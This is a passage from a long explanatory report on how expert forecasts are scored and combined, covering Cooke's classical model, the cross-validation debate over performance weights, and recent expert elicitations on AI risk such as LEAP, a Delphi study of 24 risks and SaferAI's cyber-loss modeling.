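The quadratic rule fixes this. Her score is twice the probability she gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all her stated probabilities. If she reports her true beliefs, her expected score is again 0.46. If she claims certainty, she scores 1 when she is right and −1 when she is wrong, and her expected score falls to 0.20. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if reporting one's true beliefs is the only way to get the best expected score. The logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who claims certainty and is wrong.

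These rules score one forecast at a time, whereas the classical model needs a score for a whole set of answers. Cooke proves that his weights are strictly proper in a weaker, long-run sense. Suppose an expert narrows her ranges to look more informative, so that she expects only 70% of the true answers to fall inside what she calls her 90% intervals. As the number of seed questions grows, she should expect the observed shares to approach (0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15) instead of p. I(s, p) then approaches a fixed positive number, so the statistic 2N·I(s, p) grows without limit. Her calibration score eventually falls below any cut-off, and her weight becomes zero. If she answers honestly, her statistic keeps roughly the same chi-square distribution however many questions there are, and with a low cut-off she can expect a calibration score of about one half. Cooke's proof assumes that the information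 score stays between two fixed positive limits, so a higher information score can't offset the dishonest expert's loss of calibration.

Cooke shows that relative information, the logarithmic measure used in this statistic, is strictly proper for a set of questions, but the measure of fit that most statistics courses teach is not. That measure divides each squared difference between observed and expected shares by the expected share.

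The proof holds in the long run, which may take more questions than a real study has. If the observed shares match her expectations exactly, the expert who narrowed her ranges scores 0.10 with 20 questions, which is above the usual 5% threshold, and about one in a million with 100. The proof also assumes that she sees the questions as independent and wants as much weight as possible. An expert who instead wants to influence a regulator could answer the seed questions honestly to earn weight and then shade her answer to the target question, which nobody will check. This is harder if she can't tell seed questions from target questions. Hanea and Nane mention mixing the two kinds in random order but warn that experts will recognize some seed questions about past events. Seed questions about results that haven't come out yet are easier to disguise.

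### How much the scores depend on the questions

With ten seed questions, the chi-square distribution is a rough approximation. For so few questions, we can list every possible set of counts and add up the exact probabilities. This gives Expert A a score of 0.74 instead of 0.55, and Expert B a score of 0.0095 instead of 0.014. Expert A's weight would rise from 95% to about 97.5%. The approximation does little harm here because the two experts' scores are so far apart, but it could matter more for experts with closer scores.

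A single question can matter more than the approximation. If the analyst drops one seed question whose true answer was above Expert B's 95% quantile and inside Expert A's interval, Expert B's calibration score rises from 0.014 to 0.063, above the 5% threshold. If the information scores stay the same, Expert A's weight falls from 95% to 82%. More questions reduce this sensitivity but don't remove it. Cooke and Goossens say that even with 20 questions, removing one may change an expert's score by a factor of two, though they expect the effect on the combined distribution to usually be small.

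Small differences between good scores mean little. With many questions, a perfectly calibrated expert is as likely to score between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9. Hanea and Nane show how arbitrary the differences can be. In their example, two experts give the same 5% and 95% quantiles on ten questions and the same medians on six of them. On the other four, one expert's medians are exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the formula counts an answer equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane conclude that both are well calibrated and that analysts shouldn't use the scores to make fine distinctions. The weights still depend on these differences, so if the two experts were equally informative, the one with the perfect medians would get 32% of the weight and the other 68%.

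An expert's score depends on the number of seed questions as well as the share of misses. If one of ten answers falls below an expert's 90% intervals and one falls above, the expert scores 0.83. With the same proportions in 100 questions, the score is 0.03, because the larger sample is stronger evidence that 20% of answers really fall outside the intervals. To compare studies of different sizes, the analyst keeps each expert's observed shares but uses the smaller study's number of questions, N, in the formula for both. Hanea and Nane advise against using this adjustment for anything else. When every expert on a panel has a very low score, nearly all the weight can go to one who is only slightly better than the others. Analysts have sometimes used a smaller N to spread the weight in such cases, but Hanea and Nane think the evidence since 1991 favors equal weights.

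The formula also treats the seed questions as independent. An expert who sees that the first few answers all fell outside his ranges may widen his later ranges, and then his results are no longer independent. Cooke defends the assumption partly by saying that the client wants experts who don't need to learn from the exercise. But this defense doesn't cover questions that share a cause, as several questions about AI benchmarks might. In the extreme case, one underlying event determines all ten answers, so they all land in the same interval and provide only as much evidence as one question. An expert whose probabilities are exactly right can then score no higher than about 0.001.

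Finally, the calibration score doesn't depend on where in an interval the answer falls. An answer just above the 95% quantile counts the same as one a thousand times larger, which is a serious omission if the study is about disasters. Rongen and colleagues compared this chi-square score with four alternatives that do use the position, on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies. One of them, the Anderson–Darling test, gives extra weight to the extremes and behaved much like the chi-square score. Another, the continuous ranked probability score, missed important biases. Unlike the chi-square score, all four require the analyst to assume a shape for the distribution between the quantiles the expert stated. Where experts had given five quantiles, the researchers removed two and tried to predict them from the other three, but neither method they tested did this well.

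### Agreeing on the method in advance

Cooke and Goossens have a political argument for the method as well as a statistical one. When uncertainty is large, experts disagree, and any one expert's view will suit some interested parties better than others. Looking for disinterested experts doesn't help, because experts have jobs and reputations to protect and would disagree even if they didn't. Cooke and Goossens therefore propose what they call rational consensus, in which the parties agree on how to choose the experts and combine their judgments before anyone sees the results. A party that later rejects the result has to explain what is wrong with the method and why it accepted the method earlier.

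They set four conditions that a method must meet before a reasonable party could commit to it. Scrutability means that reviewers can see all the data, including who gave each answer, and can reproduce the results. The public report identifies the answers only by expert number. Fairness means that nobody judges the experts before they have answered, so the classical model starts all experts as equals, whatever their reputation. Neutrality means that the method gives experts no reason to misstate their beliefs, which is why Cooke wanted a strictly proper score. Empirical control means that analysts test the experts' numbers against observations, which they do using the seed questions.

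Cooke and Goossens point out a weakness in using equal weights as a compromise between opposing parties. If experts tend to share their employers' views, the balance of the panel may depend on how much each side spends on research institutes. With performance weights, a party would gain little by filling a panel with poorly calibrated allies.

A party can accept all four conditions and still reject the classical model. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that some researchers on expert judgment do, although they know of no one who has named a further condition for rational consensus that the model fails. Cooke and Goossens say that one formula can't be derived from principles alone and that some choices are ad hoc, such as the range and the effective number of questions. They insist that analysts make these choices on their merits and not to influence the scores. In the cyber example, the overshoot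 and a single seed question each made a large difference. An agreement that left such choices open would give the analyst a lot of room to influence the result, so it should also fix the seed questions, the background distribution, the overshoot, the type of weights and the rule for the cut-off.

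## Do performance weights beat a plain average?

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, examined 33 studies done for clients between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects such as volcanoes, air traffic controllers' errors and the spread of Asian carp into Lake Erie. Of the 320 experts, 233 (227 by another count of the same data) had calibration scores below 0.05, and roughly a third scored below 0.0001. If all 320 had been well calibrated, only about 16 would have scored below 0.05 by chance.

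Calibration scores differ enormously between experts on the same panel. About two-thirds of the panels had at least two experts who scored above 0.05, and about a fifth had none. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), the best expert's score is typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. The pattern held in the larger collection covered by *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), where 133 of 516 experts across 49 studies scored above 0.05.

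These figures leave out a large World Health Organization project because the same experts sat on many of its panels. Those experts answered remotely and did worse than the ones in the 33 studies. Colson and Cooke think the remote format may be the reason.

Asking experts to rate one another doesn't identify the ones who perform well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of their peers matched experience and publication records but not performance. Seed questions do reveal differences in performance, but that is useful only if the experts who do well on them also do better on other questions.

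### Success on the questions that set the weights

One of the 33 studies estimated what invasive species carried by ships cost the Great Lakes region. This required estimating what fishing there would have been like if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened, which can't be observed, just as cyber losses without a given AI model can't be. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions, and their calibration scores ranged from about 0.000000002 to 0.45. Equal weights scored 0.04, while performance weights, which used only two of the nine experts, scored 0.93. On the target questions, the two methods gave similar medians, but the equal-weight intervals were on average a third wider.

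Performance weights also did better than equal weights on the seed questions in most of the other studies. They had the higher calibration score in 26 of the 33, the higher information score in 32, and the higher combined score, which is the product of the two, in 31. When Cooke added a third method, averaging the experts' quantiles, performance weights had the best combined score in 26 studies, averaged quantiles in 4 and equal weights in 3.

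As with the nuclear panels, this proves little, because the same answers were used to set the weights and to judge the result. Suppose ten experts are all perfectly calibrated and differ only in luck. Their scores would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The top scorer would average about 0.9 on those questions but about 0.5 on new ones. Colson and Cooke found that equal weights had the better calibration score in 30% of the studies when performance weights were set without searching for the best cut-off.

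### Two cases with observed targets

The fairest test would compare the two methods on the target questions, but researchers rarely learn the answers. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, collected the 45 studies done up to 2006. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later observed the target quantities in only two of those studies and in none of the next 33. Two cases are too few to show which method is better.

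The Great Lakes study may offer another test. Some of its 41 target questions asked for the 2025 values of quantities such as the commercial fish catch, and at least some of those values should now be available. Comparing them with the nine experts' answers would be an easy and unusually direct test. The questions about what the Great Lakes would be like without the seaway can never be checked this way.

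### The dispute over cross-validation

Researchers have therefore mostly relied on cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the seed questions (the training set) and score the combined forecast on the rest (the test set). Cooke, who invented the method, reviews the early attempts in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013).

| Test | Studies | Training and test questions | Performance weights ahead |
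|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | Hold out one question at a time | 9 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 | Train on half, test on half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014 | 62 | Every possible split | 45 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 | Train on 80%, test on 20% | 26 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2019 | 49, including the previous 33 | Train on 80%, test on 20% | 42 studies |

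Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the method's success would carry over to new questions. In each study, he removed one seed question, used the others to set the experts' weights, predicted the missing answer, and repeated this for every seed question. Performance weights beat the plain average in nine of the 14 studies he examined. This is weak evidence that they do better, since a fair coin gives nine or more heads in 14 tosses about 21% of the time. The studies also weren't a random sample.

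Lin and Cheng applied the same procedure to more of the data. In 2008 they found performance weights significantly better than a plain average across 28 studies, but in 2009, with 40 studies, they found no significant difference. Cooke later compared their 2008 figures with the published ones and found that many didn't match. For a study of space debris, they reported a combined score of 0.000006 for performance weights on the original seed questions, while the published score was 0.25. He also couldn't match six of their 28 studies to the database with any certainty. Neither result is strong evidence until someone explains these differences.

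Cooke also objects to holding out one question at a time. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so a rule that weights them by how probable they made the results gives each half the weight, and the combined chance of heads is 50%. If the analyst holds out one of the tails, the other nine tosses favor the first expert by four to one. The combined chance of heads rises to 68%, so the held-out tail gets a probability of only 32%. A held-out head also gets 32%. Scored this way over all ten tosses, the weighted forecast gives the results a probability about 87 times lower than a plain average does, even though the two forecasts are identical when the weights are based on all the data.

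The effect comes from unstable weights. Cooke's coin example uses a simpler rule than his own and assumes an exact tie, where a single toss matters most, but real studies have unstable weights too. In the nuclear panel on atmospheric dispersion, one expert could get anywhere from 40% to 100% of the weight, depending on which of the 23 seed questions was removed. Cooke's objection to the test is reasonable, but the instability is also a weakness of the weights, because an analyst has only one set of seed questions and might easily have chosen a slightly different one.

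Cooke's own test split the questions in half. He puts the probability of 20 or more wins in 26 comparisons at about 0.1% if the methods were equally good, but that is the probability of 21 or more. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.5%, and even that assumes the comparisons are independent, although they come from only 13 panels.

Flandoli and colleagues tested five datasets with random splits, using their own version of the software. According to Cooke, their program chose the cut-off incorrectly and mixed up two background distributions. Correcting these errors hurt performance weighting, Cooke's own method. For a study of Vesuvius, with eight training questions and eight test questions, the faulty program gave performance weights a combined score of 0.377 and equal weights 0.365. A program checked against the standard software gave performance weights 0.231 and equal weights 0.380,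 so equal weights did clearly better.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, who supplied the checked program, used every possible division of the seed questions. Ten questions can be divided in 1,022 ways, and in total they produced about 75 million predictions. The combined score for performance weights was typically about 2.5 times the score for equal weights. The performance-weighted median was also closer to the true answer than the equal-weighted median in 74% of the predictions.

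Using every split avoids an arbitrary choice, but it includes many training sets that are too small to distinguish good experts from bad ones. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90% intervals contain the answer only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher score 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten. But moving a question into the training set leaves one fewer for testing the result.

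Colson and Cooke chose to use 80% of the seed questions for training. A study with ten seed questions has 45 possible training sets of eight, and the analyst averages the scores on the two remaining questions across all 45. If performance weights and a plain average were equally good, the probability of 26 or more wins in 33 studies would be about 1 in 1,000. For the 2019 result of 42 wins in 49 studies, it would be about 2 in 10 million.

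Those probabilities also assume that the studies are independent, but eight of the 49 were about grants made by the same foundation, and four were about antibiotic resistance in different European countries. The true odds are therefore less extreme, but the studies would have to overlap much more than this for chance to explain 42 wins.

Most of this evidence comes from people close to the method. Cooke invented it, and Colson's research center conducted at least eight of the 33 studies. Mazzuchi worked on the 2014 test and later published with Cooke. Outsiders' tests were less favorable, but they were also smaller or had the data and software problems that Cooke describes. The expert data and standard software are public, so an independent group could repeat the later tests without interviewing anyone.

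### What performance weights gain and lose

Performance weights score higher in these tests because they give more informative forecasts. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, the performance-weighted forecasts had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the plain average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average between 0.50 and 0.56 on test sets of this size, so the plain average was about as well calibrated as such a test can show, and the performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated. But Colson and Cooke found the performance-weighted forecasts about twice as informative. When they multiplied calibration by informativeness, the performance-weighted score was typically 1.6 times that of the plain average.

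Because the test sets are small, information affects the outcome more than it affects the weights, which depend mostly on calibration. With two test questions, only five calibration scores are possible, and averaging over 45 test sets brings the two methods' scores even closer together. A twofold difference in information can then decide which method wins.

Whether a narrower distribution is worth the loss of calibration depends on how the forecast will be used. A planner choosing between two budgets may prefer it, but a regulator estimating how bad a rare accident could be has more to lose from an interval that is too narrow. The loss of calibration should be smaller in an actual study, which sets the weights using all the seed questions instead of 80% of them, but measuring how much smaller would require additional questions.

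The advantage also depends on having at least one very good expert. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights typically had 2.1 times the combined score of equal weights. In the other studies, the ratio was only 1.2. The number of experts and the number of seed questions mattered less.

The success of performance weights across many studies doesn't validate the weights in any one study. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Each training set used 13 of those questions, which gives 560 possible sets. Eight experts received weight on at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero on some sets to 100% on others. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the procedure and not a particular set of weights.

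### Averaging distributions or quantiles

Some of the improvement that Cooke and his coauthors report can be had without performance weights. Many analysts combine forecasts by averaging the experts' 5% quantiles, then their medians, then their 95% quantiles. This is easier than averaging the distributions, and Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler argued for it in 2013 on the grounds that averaged distributions are too wide.

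Cooke and colleagues give an example of how averaging experts' quantiles can go wrong. One expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. Averaging the distributions keeps probability near both experts' ranges.

The difference is smaller for the two cyber-loss experts in the first section, whose ranges overlap. Averaging their quantiles gives a 90% interval from $60 million to $300 million. Averaging their distributions with equal weights gives a wider interval, from roughly $26 million to $375 million, which reflects their disagreement.

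Averaged quantiles were more informative than equally weighted distributions in all but one of the 33 studies. But their calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 studies and below 0.0001 in four, whereas Colson and Cooke never found a score below 0.04 for equal weights. This is strong evidence that averaging quantiles produces overconfident forecasts. Neither method uses the experts' scores, so the result doesn't depend on choosing weights from the same answers used to test them.

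Averaging the experts' distributions also gives better single-number predictions than averaging their medians. Across the 49 studies, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.29 times the error from the median of the equally weighted distribution and 1.58 times the error from the median of the performance-weighted one. About half of the improvement came from averaging distributions, which doesn't require seed questions. Cooke and colleagues don't report holding back any questions for this comparison, so some of the remaining advantage of performance weighting may be luck.

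A year later, *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found a narrower gap, using 530 experts and 580 seed questions. It reports that performance weights improved on averaged medians by 65% and equal weights by 46%. If these improvements were calculated as before, the equal-weight error was only about 13% larger than the performance-weight error.

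### Do the experts really differ?

Cross-validation tests whether a combination of experts performs well. In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke instead test whether the scores of experts in a panel differ by more than luck would explain. What they call the random expert hypothesis is that luck explains all the differences, so an expert with a high score had a good day or happened to get suitable questions.

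To test whether scores reflect only luck, the researchers shuffle the answers within a panel. Each scrambled expert gets one real expert's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on, until every answer is assigned. If scores do reflect only luck, those in the scrambled panels should be similar to those in the real one. If one expert is consistently good, shuffling spreads her good answers across the panel, so high scores become less likely.

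Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled averages, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. It was above the median in 42 studies. Overall, they reject the hypothesis that the real panels differ from the scrambled ones only by chance, with a p-value of about three in a trillion.

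The test gives convincing evidence that some experts in these panels were consistently better than others across the seed questions. It is more powerful than cross-validation because it needs no split into training and test sets. Cooke and colleagues also estimate that luck is the right explanation for about 11 of the 49 panels. That estimate is doubtful because they got it by adding up p-values, and a p-value isn't the probability that luck is the explanation.

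A consistent difference between experts within one set of questions may not reflect a lasting difference in skill. Each expert answered in a single study, and an expert who habitually gives ranges that are too narrow would do badly throughout it, however much she knows about the subject. The test doesn't show that she would do badly again a year later, after seeing her results, or on a different kind of question.

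Rejecting the random expert hypothesis doesn't mean rejecting equal weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. An analyst can believe that experts differ and still use equal weights, because ten questions may be too few to estimate the differences well and the experts' errors may cancel out. In the nuclear panel on early health effects, for example, the plain average was much better calibrated than any individual expert.

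### The critics' case

Researchers outside Cooke's group are less sure that weights are worth the effort. In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature across many fields and found no agreement on the best way to combine forecasts. They describe the gains from more advanced methods over equal weights as marginal. But the works they cite for this date from 1971 to 1999, so their judgment doesn't account for the cross-validation studies.

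The more serious objection concerns the seed questions. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, draw on Bolger's work with Gene Rowe to argue that the choice of experts and of combination method should depend on how many seed questions there are, how good they are, and how closely they resemble the target. People come to judge uncertainty well only on tasks that let them learn from experience, and they may do badly on tasks unlike their normal work. A fisheries scientist who sees the catch figures every year can learn how far off her estimates tend to be, but she never finds out what the catch would have been without the seaway.

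Cross-validation can't answer this objection, because the questions it holds out are also seed questions. Colson and Cooke agree that seed questions should be closely related to the targets, and they expect decision makers who don't believe the seed questions are relevant to reject the weights. They reply that unscored experts offer even less assurance. That is a good argument for asking seed questions, but it doesn't show that the resulting weights will improve an estimate of something quite different.

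People often cite the Good Judgment Project as evidence that track records matter. The project, run by Tetlock's group, won a forecasting tournament held by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Colson and Cooke say the group started with more than 3,000 ordinary citizens and used their results to select a small number of superforecasters. Its best algorithms gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

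That supports weighting people by their results when there are many results. The tournament ran for years and asked about current events, so forecasters could answer many questions, learn the outcomes and improve. An expert in a classical model study typically answers about ten seed questions, once. McAndrew and colleagues describe the mathematical result that averaging differing forecasts that are each well calibrated produces a distribution that is too spread out. The second step, pushing the average toward the extremes, corrects for this. Most experts in Cooke's data are overconfident, so there the extra spread helps correct their errors, which probably explains why equal weights are so well calibrated.

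Defenders of facilitated consensus would rather have the experts talk to one another. In the Sheffield method, developed by Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, each expert first makes a private judgment. The group then discusses the differences with a facilitator and agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The best argument for discussion is that one expert may know about a measurement or a flaw in a model that would change everyone else's mind. Averaging fixed answers loses that information, whatever the weights. Bolger and Wright make a similar case for the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates between rounds. They consider feedback about other people's reasons the key to improving opinions.

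Colson and Cooke object that group dynamics can spoil such discussions, a worry the NRC shares. Agreement is also no evidence of calibration. The cross-validation studies don't settle the dispute, because they compare ways of averaging separate answers and include no facilitated groups. For a fair comparison, the facilitator could also ask the group to agree on distributions for the seed questions, and the analyst could score those the same way as the averages of the experts' private answers.

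## How are experts' judgments about AI collected and combined now?

Four research groups have published large or detailed sets of expert estimates about AI, and all of them give each expert equal weight. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016 about when machines will be able to do people's work. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) new questions every few months. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asks cybersecurity experts about the separate steps of an attack and uses their answers to calculate the yearly losses.

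| Effort | Experts | Form of the answers | Rule of combination | Check against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Three points on a probability curve | Average of the fitted curves | Too early for the main milestones |
| LEAP, ninth wave, 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | Probabilities, dates and amounts | Median of each group | Possible for short-run questions |
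| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | 100 points spread over five levels of harm | Mean | Only a rough comparison with other forecasts |
| SaferAI ransomware model, 2025 | 9 cybersecurity experts | Best guess, lowest and highest plausible values, and confidence | Average of the experts' distributions | Losses without AI only |

None of these combined estimates weights participants by how well they answered seed questions. LEAP comes closest, because it includes superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their past accuracy. But it reports their median alongside the experts' median instead of giving them more weight, and Todd's comparison suggested that a good record on other subjects may not carry over to AI.

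### Surveys and standing panels

Sarma and colleagues cite two medians from the AI Impacts survey of late 2023, which put the full automation of labor 69 years after machines that outperform humans at every task. Every occupation consists of tasks, so full automation shouldn't come later. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the gap probably comes from how the survey framed them.

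People also tend to give later forecasts when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone by a certain year, and others gave the year by which the probability would reach a certain level. The analysts fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves. Averaging across thousands of respondents largely cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove an error that the wording causes in everyone.

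LEAP also asks about the near future, so some of its forecasts can be checked fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a wave that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. One question was about the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly through 2030, and $31 billion and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Losses doubled in the three years to 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, which is above even the higher forecast.

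The FBI's total for 2026 will provide a limited first check on the two forecasts. Each forecast depends on how far AI has progressed by 2030, so nobody will know for years which one to score. A total of $28 billion would fit both about equally well, while $45 billion would suggest that both were too low.

Small details of a question can also decide whether a forecast counts as right. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models. When only a few questions have been resolved, one such ruling could noticeably change a forecaster's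 score.

Most of the wave's questions about harm will take much longer to resolve. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

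### What agreement in the Delphi study means

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries who had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, and risk specialists from financial firms. They answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them finished every round. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and could then revise their own. They rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

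For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts made one set of estimates assuming business as usual and another assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

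| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Mean chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

With business as usual, the mean was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, it was at least 10% for five risks and still above 5% for all 24.

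The confidence intervals show how much the mean might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure how much the experts disagreed or how wrong they might all be. If Saeri and colleagues had recruited ten times as many people with the same biases, the intervals would have been about a third as wide, but the means would have been no more accurate.

Taking the mean also raises an estimate if a few experts are very worried. Suppose nine experts give a catastrophe a 2% chance and the tenth gives it 92%. The mean is 11% and the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the choice between mean and median could matter a lot here.

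The Delphi estimates look high beside LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for a single category of risk, even though its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. Differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The Delphi scale also counts damage to rights and institutions, and it covers harm over five years, so an expert who added up the losses could call a risk catastrophic if it cost $20 billion a year, without any single large event.

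Saeri and colleagues point out that the 18 estimates of 10% or more can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because nobody asked the experts how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent but only 10% if they always happened together. Many of the risks overlap; for example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk.

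Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus in the experts' ratings, from 1 to 5, of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, but not in these probabilities. Consensus required at least 90% of the ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Of the cases where the median vulnerability was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those where it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Part of this difference comes from the scale. Since nobody can go above 5, a median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose it. A median of 3 doesn't require this, because the other answers can lie on both sides of it.

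Even real agreement wouldn't show that the experts are right. They read the same reasons between rounds, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The only external support they give is that the estimates are broadly within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. This is a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's estimates for 2030 were far lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%, but it asked about events that kill 800 million people.

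The rounds were more useful for finding faulty questions. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves. The experts' written reasons showed that they didn't know how to rate it on a scale designed for harm to people, and that some low ratings reflected this confusion rather than a judgment that the risk is small. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main figures.

### From a benchmark task to a probability

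SaferAI asks narrower questions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes its pilot, which used a scenario in which criminals break into a large American company by sending carefully targeted emails. The attack model has six parts: the number of criminal groups, their attempts per year, the chance that the emails work, the chance that the group then creates and installs working malware, the chance that it then achieves its aims, and the damage. The pilot covered only the malware step. Professional forecasters in another study had put that step's chance of success without AI at 25%, and the researchers gave the experts this figure as a starting point.

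The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, to describe how capable an AI model was. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which roughly ranks the puzzles by difficulty. The experts considered five puzzles, with fastest times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest puzzle the criminals' AI model could solve and estimated the chance that the malware step would succeed. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the puzzle and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

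In the second puzzle, the solver must find a memory flaw in a program's source code, and the fastest team needed 42 minutes. The experts worked in two separate groups. After discussion, the first group estimated 45%, 41%, 35% and 45%, and the second estimated 27%, 28% and 28%. The average of all seven is about 36%, but the first group's average is 41.5% and the second's is 27.7%. The first group thinks the AI model makes a big difference, while the second thinks it makes almost none.

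The groups disagreed about what we can learn from puzzles. The first argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second argued that a puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well. More puzzles wouldn't settle this disagreement, and Murray and colleagues recommend evaluations closer to the real task, such as studies that measure people's success with and without AI.

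Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together. On the same puzzle, the first group's estimates ranged from 35% to 55% before discussion and from 35% to 45% after it. The second group's range shrank from about five points to one. The analyst is left with closer to two opinions than seven, and the average depends on how many people were in each group. But discussion can also correct mistakes. On the first and easiest puzzle, one expert moved from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else, which suggests that the expert had misunderstood the question at first.

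Overall, the experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. The upper figures come from few people. Two of the nine participants left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who had misread the question, which left five for the harder puzzles. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

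### From probabilities to dollars

In a model like this, the expected loss is the product of all the parts. If the chance of the malware step rises from 25% to 35% and nothing else changes, the expected loss rises by 40%. At 65%, it is 2.6 times as large as at 25%.

SaferAI then expanded the pilot into a general method, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides into six steps. The analysts choose scenarios, break each one into parts, and estimate each part as it would be without AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, ask experts how each part would change at different scores, and combine the answers.

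*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this to nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a major state. Human experts estimated AI's effect on only one, ransomware attacks on small firms. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight kinds of attack, it used language models to simulate experts. The human study cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

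Without AI, the ransomware model has 10 criminal groups that each attack 200 firms a year. An attack succeeds 6.4% of the time and costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the yearly loss is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

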